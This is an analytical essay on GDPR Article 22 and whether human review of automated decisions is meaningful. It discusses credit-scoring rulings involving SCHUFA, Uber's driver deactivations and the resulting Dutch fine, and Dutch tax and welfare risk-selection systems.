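The CJEU returned to credit scores on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the customer must receive an explanation that enables them to understand and challenge the decision. The judgment, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), entitles people to learn "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, as quoted in datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*.

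The German lawyer Pfitzer explains in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (2026) that a company does not have to hand over a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation. But it can't refuse to answer just by invoking a trade secret. According to Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), it must put that claim before the competent authority or court. The formula would be less useful to Ms Novak than knowing that the software used her income from a half-time year, and that her present salary would add 29 points and take her above the threshold.

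The officer reviewing her case needs those facts as much as she does. If the screen shows only "182", the officer can accept the score or disregard it, but cannot correct it. An officer who knows which income figure the software used can find the mistake by checking the payslips. The officer also needs to know the weights, because one who doesn't know that the score already includes savings may mark Ms Novak down for low savings a second time.

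But Article 15 gives this right to the applicant, and the officer has no equivalent. The CJEU observed in OQ's case that lenders generally lack the information, so a bank that buys scores and wants meaningful review would have to obtain it from the agency by contract. Without it, the officer may have full authority to overrule the score but no good reason to do so in any particular case.

### Who has to prove reliance

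Rijo's overview, published in October 2026, still bases its account of the CJEU's position on these two judgments. Neither judgment explains how a refused applicant can prove what happened inside a bank, and German courts reached opposite conclusions in 2025. The regional court in Bayreuth presumed that a company that pays for scores relies on them, unless someone shows otherwise (LG Bayreuth, *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall*, 2025). Two months later, the appeal court in Nuremberg held that a mere possibility of influence is not enough (OLG Nürnberg, *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar*, 2025). The Stuttgart appeal court went further and classified scoring as profiling but not as an automated decision, according to Reed Smith's *IT Data Protection Update Germany* (2026).

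The Bayreuth presumption favors claimants too much, because Bank B also pays for scores. The stricter approach has a worse problem, because it requires evidence that only the bank has.

On 21 October 2026, in four cases against SCHUFA, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that calculating a score is a decision, but held that the right to an explanation arises only if a third party relied heavily on the score in deciding about a contract. Pfitzer describes one claimant whose letter from SCHUFA gave probabilities of payment between 2.13% and 22.43% for enquiries from the same bank, without explaining the difference. The Federal Court disagreed with the Dresden appeal court, which had ordered SCHUFA to explain more and had considered it irrelevant whether the scores had harmed him.

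The court then made that reliance much easier to prove. The claimant has to show that the agency sent a score to a company and that the company, or an affiliate, made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. The court will then presume that the score was decisive unless the agency casts doubt on this. Hubrig compares the score to lightning and the refusal that closely follows it to thunder. SCHUFA had support from six appeal courts that demanded more of claimants. The court was not persuaded by the argument that banking law obliges banks to assess creditworthiness independently, because such a duty does not show how much weight a score has in practice.

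A refusal soon after a score arrives is weak evidence that the score influenced it. Bank B also refuses about a quarter of the applicants near the threshold soon after it receives their scores, although the scores make little difference there. But the presumption is rebuttable, and a comparison like the one above could serve as evidence against it. SCHUFA may have difficulty making that comparison, because the bank holds the refusal data and may not want to share them.

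SCHUFA formally won all four appeals, and the Dresden court must hear the cases again. But *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the written reasons reject SCHUFA's general claim of trade secrecy. If a score did decide a contract, SCHUFA has to explain how it rated each type of data and weighed the ratings against each other.

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), also requires an actual decision. A mail-order company had looked up a man's score in April 2019, and a lower court found that a poor score could lead the company to automatically refuse to let a customer pay by invoice or instalments. On 11 June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned the judgment because the lower court had not established that the company took any particular decision about him. On those findings, the German presumption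 would not have helped him, because it also requires an unfavourable decision.

An agency may face serious consequences when someone can point to a decision. In September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the agency KSV1870 from calculating and transmitting a complainant's scores for automated decisions without his consent. The case began with his online application to an energy supplier. *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, published by datenschutz-notizen, presents the case as a direct application of the SCHUFA ruling.

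Hubrig objects that people can now learn how an agency weighs their data only after a refusal has harmed them. This delays the correction of errors, because someone in Ms Novak's position would discover the cause of a low score only after losing the mortgage. She could request her stored data beforehand and might spot the old income figure, but she would not know how much it affected her score.

A new German scoring law, due to take effect on 20 November 2026, may change this. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) says the law obliges SCHUFA to explain its methods even to people who have suffered no disadvantage, but Hubrig expects the law to keep the threshold the Federal Court applied. If Reuters is right, the dispute over proving reliance will matter less for explanations in Germany, but it will still determine whether Article 22 prohibits the scoring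 itself.

### A solar firm's credit checks

Some unlawful uses of a score fall outside Article 22. A Berlin company that finances solar systems over 20 to 25 years checked customers' SCHUFA scores before sending a technician to their homes. One man signed the preparatory form in April 2024, and a month later the company told him his score ruled out a contract. The Berlin data protection authority issued a warning, and on 28 May 2026 the city's administrative court dismissed the company's challenge to it.

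The decision depended on when the company ran the credit check. PPC Land's *Solar firm loses GDPR fight over Schufa checks run before site visits* reports that the privacy notice said the company would check creditworthiness only after drawing up a preliminary plan for the system. The court found that the earlier check had no lawful basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, which governs all processing of personal data. Good human review afterwards would not have made the check lawful.

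The company had a review department, whose written guidelines covered home ownership, technical feasibility, and the scores of both the applicant and a partner. But the company told the man that his score was the reason before anyone had inspected his roof. If the case had concerned Article 22, the guidelines alone could not have shown whether the department drew strongly on the score. The court would have needed to know how often the department accepted customers with scores as low as his.

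## Uber's driver deactivations: review in court and before the regulator

Drivers have twice accused Uber of letting software alone decide to deactivate their accounts. Four drivers sued the company in Amsterdam. All four lost in 2021, but three won on appeal in 2023. A separate complaint by French drivers led the Dutch data protection authority to fine Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. Unlike in the SCHUFA case, where one company calculated the score and another refused the loan, Uber ran the software, employed the reviewers and closed the accounts itself. The disputes were therefore about whether Uber's staff had really reviewed the decisions, and how an outsider could tell.

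### How drivers lose their accounts

When Uber deactivates a driver, the driver can no longer accept trips through its app and loses the income from them. In the years under dispute, a fraud signal or low customer ratings could start a deactivation.

Software called ERAF generated the fraud signals by applying dozens of rules for detecting different kinds of fraud, according to *Uber judgment*, the law firm BDK Advokati's account of the appeal. A Reuters report carried by CNA gives two of the suspicious patterns: taking needless detours that raise the fare, and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Uber could temporarily block an account after a signal and later close it permanently. A reviewer can check such a signal against the facts. The software may not distinguish a driver who left the motorway because of an accident from one who was inflating the fare, but traffic reports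 or a phone call would quickly show which it was.

Uber also averaged passengers' ratings and could temporarily or permanently deactivate the account of a driver whose average was low. The average is rarely miscalculated, so a reviewer has to examine the individual ratings and the reasons for them. A driver with 46 five-star and four one-star ratings averages 4.68, and so does a driver with 34 five-star and 16 four-star ratings. The four one-star ratings may all come from one bad evening, or from passengers who disliked the driver's accent, and software that uses only the average cannot detect either.

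### 2021: a review that nobody contested

HRreview's *Uber taken to court after firing drivers using automated algorithms* reported that, when the four drivers brought their case, an Uber spokesperson said the company had deactivated them only after manual reviews by a specialist team. In court, Uber said that its Operational Risk team received the fraud signals and that two of the team's employees had to agree before a driver was deactivated. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation in its judgment of 11 March 2021, which WageIndicator's *March 2021* summarises.

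The court accepted Uber's description of the team because the drivers did not contest it. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that Dutch civil procedure treats uncontested statements as proven. The court concluded that the decisions were not solely automated, so the drivers had no right to information about the software's logic. Gellert and his co-authors considered the case clear-cut because a whole team had taken the decisions. That gives the team too much credit, since a second person can also confirm a signal without reading the file.

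Requiring two reviewers to agree helps only if they judge separately. If each reviewer alone would accept 40% of wrong fraud signals, two independent reviewers would both accept only 16%, but if the second simply copies the first, they would both accept 40%. Requiring agreement also lets more drivers who committed fraud keep their accounts. If each of two independent reviewers mistakenly clears 10% of these drivers, 19% avoid deactivation. The fact that Uber had such a rule is therefore weak evidence of how many errors its staff caught.

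Two weeks earlier, the same court had reached the opposite result in another case. Six drivers, also backed by the British App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), complained that Uber had dismissed them without an explanation or a chance to appeal. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) lists irregular trips and software for manipulating the driver app among Uber's grounds. Uber did not appear, and on 24 February 2021 the court issued a default judgment that the dismissals were solely automated and that Uber had to reinstate the six. According to ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021), Uber said it had learned of the case only in April because the union's lawyers had not followed the proper procedure. In both cases, the court ruled without hearing both sides on what the reviewers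 did.

### 2023: the appeal court asks for evidence

Drivers' groups objected that the March 2021 ruling required drivers to prove they had been subject to automated decisions before they could demand any transparency, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*. A driver sees a message and a blocked account, and cannot tell whether anyone in the risk team opened the file.

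Dutch law offered arguments for both sides on the burden of proof. The general rule is that whoever relies on a fact must prove it, but Articles 5(2) and 24 of the GDPR require a controller to be able to demonstrate that it complies. Zwenne (2024) presents both rules in *Profilering en geautomatiseerde besluitvorming, andere rechten van betrokkenen, en transparantie* and quotes a March 2023 judgment against Facebook, in which the Amsterdam District Court held that the controller must prove its processing is lawful.

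On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that the drivers still had to allege, and if necessary prove, that the decisions were solely automated. But because Uber held most of the relevant information, it had to give unusually detailed reasons for denying this. Zwenneblog (2023) raises the question of whether this partly reverses the burden of proof. Formally it does not, because if Uber had supplied detailed records, the drivers would have had to show what was wrong with them. But Uber did not provide enough detail, so three of the drivers won without having to prove what happened inside the risk team.

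The German presumption about credit scores addresses the same imbalance of information, but Uber, unlike SCHUFA, had the files it needed to answer the claim.

WageIndicator's *April 2023* and BDK Advokati describe the evidence about the review. Put together, it was thin.

| Question | What the court had before it |
|---|---|
| Who reviewed the cases? | Members of a risk team in Krakow, with two employees taking the final decision |
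| How did their judgement count? | Internal protocols, but no adequate explanation of how the staff had influenced the decisions |
| What did they examine? | A rule that they must analyse other facts besides the software's signal, but no adequate showing that they did so for the three drivers who won |
| Did they speak to the driver? | An interview with the driver who lost, and no sign of contact with the other three |
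| Did conversations affect outcomes? | No examples or figures |

The last row means that Uber could not point to cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and then used the conversation to decide whether to make the deactivation permanent. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than a symbolic act. This is weaker than finding that nobody reviewed the files. The Krakow staff may have examined all three cases carefully, but the court had no good reason to believe that they did.

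Protocols describe what staff should do, so they could not show what staff did. The team's name, location and size do not show whether its members could recognise an innocent detour. The standard for reviewers that BDK Advokati draws from the ruling closely follows the Working Party's tests. Training records and examples of past overrides would have been better evidence of competence and authority than a description of the team.

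For the fourth driver, the court reached the opposite conclusion. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, which nobody disputed. The court considered that enough to make actual human intervention plausible. Uber's message to this driver had also described the behaviour that led to the deactivation, while its messages to the other three gave no specifics.

An interview is good evidence that a person took part in the review, and it can bring out facts that are not on the reviewer's screen, such as the accident on the motorway. It is weaker evidence that the person could have decided otherwise, because an employee can interview a driver about a decision that is already final. A reviewer can also exercise real judgement without phoning anyone, for example by comparing six routes with road closures and clearing the driver. The court had little else to go on, but a company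 that only scheduled interviews would not ensure that its reviewers exercised such judgement.

Because of the interview, the fourth driver also had no right to an explanation of the decision's logic. The court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people that right only where a decision is solely automated. The other three drivers did have the right, so Uber had to tell them which factors it had considered and how much weight each had at an aggregated level, and it could not refuse everything by invoking trade secrets. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) criticises the court's narrow reading, arguing that its English and French textual arguments are inconclusive and that people also need explanations where software plays a crucial supporting role. In 2020 the Austrian data protection authority had granted a request for such an explanation although the decision was not fully automated.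 Metikoš's reading would make human reviews easier to test, because under the Amsterdam court's reading a driver who wants to check whether the interviewer misunderstood the fraud signal may be unable to find out what the signal was based on.

The court decided two related cases on the same day. In one, Uber argued that passengers give the ratings and that it only averages them. The court found that calculating the average significantly affected drivers, because Uber's privacy statement listed combined ratings as a possible ground for deactivation. In the other, against the rival ride-hailing company Ola, the court treated an internal fraud score as an automated decision because Ola's further measures against the driver depended on it. Eight months later, the SCHUFA ruling applied similar reasoning to credit scores.

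The three drivers did not get their explanation immediately after winning. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* reports that the district court found on 5 October 2023 that Uber had not complied with the appeal ruling. Personnel Today adds that a further €4,000 accrued for each day of delay, and that Uber still maintained that human teams had reviewed the decisions.

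### The fine of 2026

The regulator's case began in 2020, when the French human rights association Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to the CNIL, France's data protection authority, on behalf of a different group of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The same complaint had already resulted in fines of €10 million in 2023 for informing drivers poorly and €290 million in 2024 for transferring their data outside the EU.

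The third decision, dated 17 August 2026 and announced on 21 August, concerns deactivations between 2018 and 2022. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes temporary deactivation for suspected fraud, and temporary or permanent deactivation for low ratings. The Dutch authority found that neither involved any human intervention, and that Uber had not adequately informed drivers about the automated decisions. According to PPC Land, the authority said that Uber has since stopped the conduct.

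Uber disputes much of this. It told Reuters that suspensions over suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review. It also said it had never automated permanent deactivation at all, which contradicts the authority's finding on ratings. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, reports the company as saying it "no longer" did so, which would suggest it once had. Reuters' version is safer to rely on, because Gore-Langton takes Uber's response from Reuters.

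Permanent deactivation for fraud was disputed mainly in the Amsterdam litigation. In the published summaries, the authority's findings on fraud cover only temporary blocks. Uber could therefore be right that staff reviewed every permanent closure for fraud and still have broken the law when it imposed the temporary blocks. A later review does not add human involvement to a decision that has already stopped a driver's income. The appeal court's finding about three drivers also cannot prove that nobody reviewed deactivations for low ratings.

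Even if suspensions are "usually brief", a few long ones can account for most of the working days lost. Suppose Uber suspends 1,000 drivers, 900 of them for one day and 100 for 30 days. The 100 longer suspensions account for 3,000 of the 3,900 lost working days, or 77%. To show that suspensions did little harm, Uber would need to publish how long they lasted, including the longest ones.

There is a reasonable case for blocking some accounts before anyone looks at them, since a driver who is defrauding passengers could continue during a two-day review. Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said a human should have looked at the decisions first. A company could meet that demand with less delay by having on-call staff check urgent signals within minutes, though such quick checks could easily become token ones.

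Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That is about €6.5 million per driver, but the count covers one year out of five and excludes everyone whom the software suspended over suspected fraud. PPC Land notes that the authority has not published its own count of affected drivers. Authorities must consider the number of people affected under the GDPR, so a reliable total could matter on appeal. It would not determine the fine by itself, because the legal maximum is 4% of worldwide turnover. With turnover of about €44.5 billion in 2025, Uber faced a maximum of roughly €1.78 billion and was fined a little under half of that.

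Uber has appealed, according to PPC Land, but there has been no ruling yet. Its challenges to the 2023 and 2024 fines were still pending in August. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under challenge, so the final amount may be quite different.

The public knows about the decision from the authorities' statements and from Reuters, whose journalists reviewed the document. These accounts include the authority's conclusions but not how it established that no person took part. The Amsterdam appeal is more useful to another company trying to learn what evidence would satisfy a regulator.

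### Records that could prove a review

Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible to prove from the outside that a human made a decision. A controller can prove it more easily if it keeps records during the review. For a driver flagged over detours, an entry reading "fraud confirmed in line with protocol" would add little to what Uber told the court. A useful entry would name the reviewer and record that they compared six flagged trips with road closures, found an explanation for four, phoned the driver about the other two, and decided on that basis. It would also include the driver's answer, so that others could judge whether the reviewer took it into account.

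The controller also needs to keep a copy of what the reviewer saw. If Uber later corrects a faulty route or changes a fraud rule, the current screen no longer shows whether the reviewer could reasonably have noticed the error. The controller needs separate evidence of the reviewer's training and authority, because someone can write a detailed note without being allowed to clear a driver.

Timestamps are more useful for disproving a review than for proving one. Eight seconds is plainly too short to compare six routes, but an employee who took 20 minutes may have been studying them or doing something else. The order of events is easier to establish. If the driver was blocked at 09:00 and an employee first acted at 14:00, software alone stopped the driver's income for five hours, even if the later review was careful.

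*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), which discusses British rules on meaningful human involvement, recommends logging how uncertain the model was, whether that uncertainty triggered an extra step for the reviewer, and whether and why the reviewer agreed with the model. Recording the reasons for agreement is sensible because agreeing then takes as much work as overriding. The paper also warns that the extra step may serve only to show compliance if reviewers go through it perfunctorily. Hundreds of identical reasons, for example, would suggest that reviewers were copying and pasting.

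Totals are also needed alongside records of single cases, because a company can always pick out one exemplary file. Suppose a risk team reviews 500 fraud signals in a year. It phones 120 drivers and clears 48 of them (40%), but clears only 12 of the 380 it does not phone (3%). The appeal court found that figures of this sort were missing. They would make it much harder to call the conversations symbolic, but would not prove that the calls caused the difference, because staff may have phoned mainly the drivers for whom the evidence of fraud already looked doubtful. Recording the reviewer's provisional decision before each call would help to settle this by showing how often the conversation changed the reviewer's mind.

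Even then, some of the 60 cleared drivers may have committed fraud, and some of the 440 who lost their accounts may not have. Neither the Amsterdam courts nor the published accounts of the fine give a detection rate for Uber's reviewers.

Keeping all these records has drawbacks for drivers as well as for the company. The French complaint was filed in 2020, and the resulting 2026 decision covers deactivations as far back as 2018, so Uber would have had to keep proof of the earliest reviews for eight years. The GDPR also bars controllers from keeping personal data longer than necessary, and an innocent driver would not want Uber to hold a file on suspected fraud for that long. A company could reduce the problem by deleting most case files once the time for legal challenges has passed and keeping anonymous totals, but a driver whose case is still open needs the file itself.

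## Dutch public bodies: systems that select, people who decide

The Dutch tax administration uses software to select tax returns for officials to check. The software applies a set of rules to every return and issues the tax assessment by itself if no rule is triggered. If a rule is triggered, it sets the return aside, and an official may check it before the assessment goes out. Amsterdam tried a similar system for welfare applications in 2023, and the agency that pays childcare and rent benefits used one until 2020. These systems should only select cases and let a person decide what happens next, whereas Uber's software blocked drivers before anyone had looked at their cases.

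### Why the software stops at a recommendation

These bodies use software because they are short of staff. The tax administration and the benefits agency handle millions of returns and benefits a year and can't check them all by hand (Çapkurt, 2025, *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*). In Amsterdam's trial, Slimme Check ("smart check") scored 1,582 welfare applications and flagged 408 for a closer look. If a closer look takes half an hour, checking the flagged applications takes 204 hours, compared with 791 hours for all 1,582.

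But Amsterdam could have saved the 204 hours too by letting the software reject all 408. Public bodies have several reasons not to do this, some with much better evidence than others.

The best-documented reason is the law. The Dutch act that supplements the GDPR lets public bodies make solely automated decisions unless they base them on profiling. Its drafters had in mind decisions such as granting child benefit, where the rules leave officials little discretion. The tax administration's practice is closely in line with this, with software completing the returns that need no judgement and officials handling the doubtful ones. After the SCHUFA ruling, the finance ministry's state secretaries began to doubt whether even the selection was lawful. In March 2024 the state's lawyers advised that choosing someone for an extra check on the basis of a profile was probably itself a solely automated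 decision. As Çapkurt explains, no Dutch statute authorised such choices, so on that advice all risk profiling by public bodies would have been unlawful.

Errors are another good reason to keep officials involved, though agencies may not have measured them. A selection rule applies a generalisation to an individual. The Dutch data protection authority gives the example of a rule that assumes first-time homeowners often make mistakes in their tax returns. The software can establish that someone has just bought a first home, but not that the return is wrong. An agency that altered every selected return would therefore change many that were accurate. Yet fewer than one in ten of the tax administration's selection systems use criteria that came from statistical analysis, so known error rates probably did not persuade it to keep officials involved.

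Amsterdam did examine the performance of its software, Slimme Check, which picked out applications worth investigating more effectively than the manual process did. The city still abandoned the software because it could not rule out bias with certainty. Çapkurt objects that nobody can ever rule out bias completely, and that the city should have asked how much bias was acceptable.

An official can also take account of facts that the software doesn't have. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), draft guidance from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes an algorithm that treats an exceptionally high amount as a sign of fraud when someone has merely misplaced a comma. An empty address field may look suspicious although the person has a protected address. Some facts don't exist yet when the software runs, such as what the person would say if asked. Dutch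 administrative law often requires an agency to ask before it decides against someone. It exempts most purely financial decisions, provided that an appeal can completely undo the harm. An unexpected demand for a large sum within a few weeks may not qualify, because someone might sell a car to pay it. These examples don't show how often officials discover such facts.

A public body must explain its decisions, and its officials may be able to give only part of that explanation. An official who has examined a file can say what was wrong with it but may be unable to explain why the software chose it. In a case decided in December 2020, the city of Eindhoven could not say why an address had seemed worth investigating, and the Netherlands' highest social security court could not assess whether the profiling had respected the resident's privacy. Even a careful home visit would not have shown why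 the address was selected.

For the same reason, human review gives an agency only limited protection against liability. According to Çapkurt, Dutch courts usually exclude evidence that an agency obtained by violating a fundamental right, but they don't automatically exclude it if the agency only breached the GDPR. A welfare office could therefore lose a fraud case because it selected the person unlawfully, even if the official who later found the fraud did everything right. Human review does reduce the risk of a fine under Article 22, and Uber's case shows that these fines can be very large.

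There is very little evidence on acceptance by staff and the public. Amsterdam told welfare applicants about Slimme Check and let them opt out, and nobody did. They may have trusted it, feared that opting out would look suspicious, or not read the notice. The city's court of audit found that officials and suppliers did not want people to associate their algorithms with "profiling". This suggests they expected disapproval, but it is not evidence that a human reviewer would have reduced it.

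### The advice of October 2024

The finance ministry asked the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, whether it needed new legislation. The authority's conclusion in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) was much more favourable to the ministry than that of the state's lawyers. A public body may use automated risk selection without a specific law if it meets five conditions. First, it must examine and deal with the risk of discrimination in advance. Second, it must check periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway. Third, the person may face consequences only after meaningful human involvement. Fourth, the selection may not automatically have other significant effects. Fifth, the person must be able to learn about the selection, normally no later than when the final decision arrives.

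The authority reached this conclusion even though it treats selection as a decision. It reads "decision" broadly, as any choice by a system that has consequences for someone. It also reads "profiling" broadly. Software that sets aside every return above a certain amount is profiling if it does so because large amounts tend to go with errors, but not if it does so because a different statutory tax rate applies above that amount. When software marks 1% of applications as risky, it also profiles the other 99% by marking them as low-risk.

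Selection falls outside the ban because it normally has only a limited effect. According to the authority, answering extra questions, waiting longer for an assessment or having an official go through the whole return does not affect people significantly. Nor does a greater chance that an official will discover a mistake. Any serious consequence therefore follows only after a person has reviewed the file that the software selected. The authority distinguished three situations in the handling of tax returns.

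| What happens to the return | Who determines the outcome | The authority's view of Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| No rule selects it, and the assessment follows the return | Software | The article applies, but Dutch law permits the decision because the assessment is not based on profiling |
| A rule selects it, and an official checks it | The official | The article does not apply if the check is meaningful |
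| The selection automatically causes lasting or repeated disadvantages | Software | The article prohibits this unless a specific law allows it |

In the first row, profiling determines that no official will look at the return, but the amount of tax depends on figures from the taxpayer, an employer or a bank. The authority treats these as two decisions, of which only the first involves profiling. It reasons that the first has no significant effect because the taxpayer gets the assessment that the return implied.

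For the second row, the official must at least check whether the assumption behind the selection is true in this case. If the software set a return aside because the taxpayer had just bought a first home, the official has to check whether that person made the kind of mistake new homeowners make. An official who doesn't know how the rule works can't do this, and the authority says the decision may then count as solely automated.

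All this depended on what officials did in practice, which the authority had not investigated. The government nevertheless adopted the authority's conclusion in December 2024. When parliament asked it to publish all the profiling algorithms used across government, it declined, citing the advice and arguing that systems meeting the conditions fall outside the ban. Its answer did not identify which systems met them.

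### What the tax administration could not show

In March 2025 the authority asked the tax administration about its selection systems. *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025 (2025-007107)* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) analyses the answers, which covered more than 100 systems in use, the oldest from 1994 or 1995. For about 40% of the systems, the selection criteria came from "general experience", and for nearly 15% nobody had recorded their source. Almost 30% had what the tax administration called a scientific or legal basis. The tax administration had carried out a data protection impact assessment for fewer than 10% of the systems and had tested only a handful for bias.

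According to the tax administration, officials were involved in more than three quarters of the systems. Almost 15% had no human involvement, and the administration did not know about the small remainder. A system without an official isn't necessarily illegal, because its output may have no significant effect or may not involve profiling. Reported human involvement also doesn't show that the official does more than click. The authority told the tax administration to investigate both groups.

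Its covering letter, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), urgently requested a plan, due by 1 December, for testing every system against the legal requirements. The tax administration also had to consider whether some systems needed specific legislation after all. The Ministerie van Financiën (2025), in *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie*, accepted the request and made it part of a five-year supervision arrangement that had begun in April 2024.

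The authority suggested addressing the selection criteria and discrimination before human involvement. That order makes sense because an official who handles one file at a time can reject an unjustified selection but can't easily notice that a rule selects one group too often. If a rule wrongly sets aside the returns of 300 disabled people and 50 officials clear six each, the officials will have corrected every error they saw, but the rule will still select the same people next year.

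The authority recommended comparing selected cases with a random sample to find such patterns. It also required evidence that a system finds more violations than random checks would. Suppose officials find mistakes in 300 of 1,000 selected returns and in 60 of 1,000 random ones. Selection then finds mistakes five times as often as random checks, but 700 of the people selected had returns in which officials found no mistakes. To see whether those 700 disproportionately belong to one group, the tax administration may need data about health or ethnic origin that it is normally not allowed to use. *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole* (Monterie, 2026) reports that the authority accepted in September 2026 that the tax administration could use sensitive data for discrimination checks in exceptional cases.

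The authority confirmed in *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026) that the plan arrived on the day of the deadline. The plan covered existing systems and a procedure for new ones. Practice has changed more slowly. In November 2026 the ministry sent parliament the authority's report on the period from 2024 to mid-2026. The ministry's accompanying letter, *Staat van de gegevensbescherming bij de Belastingdienst* (2026), called the report sharp and clear. The tax administration failed on ten of the twelve subjects examined, according to Metro's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026). One finding was that the administration could not demonstrate meaningful human involvement. As in the case of the three drivers who succeeded against Uber, the lack of evidence doesn't prove that officials failed to review the files properly. A spokesperson said that putting data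 protection in order everywhere would take several more years.

### When being selected is the harm

Çapkurt disagrees with the authority about the effect of selection. Anyone who applies for a benefit has to expect checks, but in her view the choice of whom to check should not depend solely on a profile. If it does, the choice to investigate is probably itself a decision that Article 22 prohibits. She also thinks the authority pays too much attention to what the official knows about the algorithm. An official may understand a rule perfectly and still visit someone's home only because of the score. Since the SCHUFA ruling, the question is how far the score determines the official's next step.

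By that test, she considers Slimme Check probably lawful under Article 22. Staff went through a six-question checklist before deciding whether an investigator should examine a flagged application, so the score alone did not lead to a home visit.

The benefits agency's risk model is much stronger evidence that selection can do harm even when a person makes the decision. The model scored claims for childcare and rent benefits, and a special team examined the high-risk ones by hand. A state secretary later stressed that staff had always made the decisions about entitlement. The team knew that a claim was high-risk but not why. Its members told researchers from the accountancy firm PwC that they requested evidence as instructed and may have searched it extra carefully for something to confirm the score.

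The model disproportionately selected people who lived in cities, lacked Dutch nationality, had a household income below €20,000 and were raising children alone. The check itself burdened parents, who had to produce annual statements, records of childcare hours and proof of payment, sometimes for several years. A high score could also bring in the fraud team, which could enter the person in a register of suspected fraud. Half the people in that register were also on a watch list, so staff examined every new claim or change by hand for a long time. PwC could not establish how often a risk score had caused a registration, because registrations could also have other causes. In one set of joint investigations, however, the score was the only reason the agency put forward 56 of the 561 addresses.

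The authority's fourth condition would prohibit much of this, especially automatic sharing and repeated checks. It does less about the suspicion with which an official may read a selected file. Çapkurt's approach would reach further back in the process, but she acknowledges that nobody can apply it without knowing how the score influenced staff, and the benefits agency's records no longer show that.

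A tax case illustrates how the same person can be selected repeatedly without anyone sharing a score. In September 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the return of a woman whom the software had selected because officials had corrected an earlier return and because she had claimed high medical and transport costs relative to her income. Either reason may be sensible in a single year, but a chronically ill person on a low income has high costs every year, and one correction can make the next check more likely. Suppose a rule selects 5% of ordinary taxpayers each year and 60% of people in her position. On average, an ordinary taxpayer would be checked once every 20 years, and she would be checked three times every five years. The authority mentions chronically ill and disabled people as a group for whom repeated selection could become a significant effect.

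The government replied to Çapkurt on 1 July 2025. In *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen*, state secretaries Van Marum and Struycken (2025) conceded that the five conditions do not match Article 22 neatly, but said this was understandable because the conditions apply to selection that falls outside the ban. They said that profiling alone is not prohibited, and that no specific law is necessary if officials use the result only to decide whether to ask questions or gather information. They saw no conflict with the SCHUFA ruling because, as far as they knew, consequences in practice followed only after meaningful human involvement.

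This last statement was more confident than the evidence allowed. The answers that the tax administration had sent to the data protection authority on 17 April included systems with no human involvement, or none that anyone could confirm. The systems without human involvement may all have been harmless, so the figures don't refute the state secretaries, but nobody had yet done the work needed to justify their assurance.

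Çapkurt also objects that profiling interferes with private life, and that the European Convention on Human Rights requires a legal basis for this interference whether or not Article 22 applies. The state secretaries agreed, and pointed to the laws that give public bodies their tasks. Those laws may be enough for comparing a tax return with an employer's figures, but Dutch courts have demanded more for intrusive methods. In 2017 the Supreme Court found that a general duty to supply information to tax inspectors was too imprecise a basis for using a year of motorway number-plate photographs. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a system that linked government data to detect fraud, partly because it contained too little information about how the risk model worked.

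### The people nobody reviews

Selection also determines who gets no human review. Reuben Binns and Michael Veale pointed out in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, a 2021 article on decisions made in several stages, that an organisation may have adequate human input overall while decisions about one group of people remain entirely automated.

Suppose 10,000 people file tax returns. Mistakes in 600 returns would lead to underpayment, and mistakes in another 200, such as a forgotten deduction, would lead to overpayment. The software selects 1,000 returns for review, including 300 with underpayments but only 20 with overpayments, because its rules are designed to find lost revenue. Officials catch 80% of the mistakes in the returns they review, so they correct 240 underpayments and 16 overpayments.

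Officials detect 80% of the mistakes in the returns they review, but the whole procedure corrects only 256 of 800 mistakes, or 32%. It corrects 8% of the mistakes that lead people to overpay. Of the 184 people who still pay too much, 180 had returns that no official reviewed. They can object to the assessment, but someone who forgot a deduction when filing will probably not remember it when the assessment matches the return exactly.

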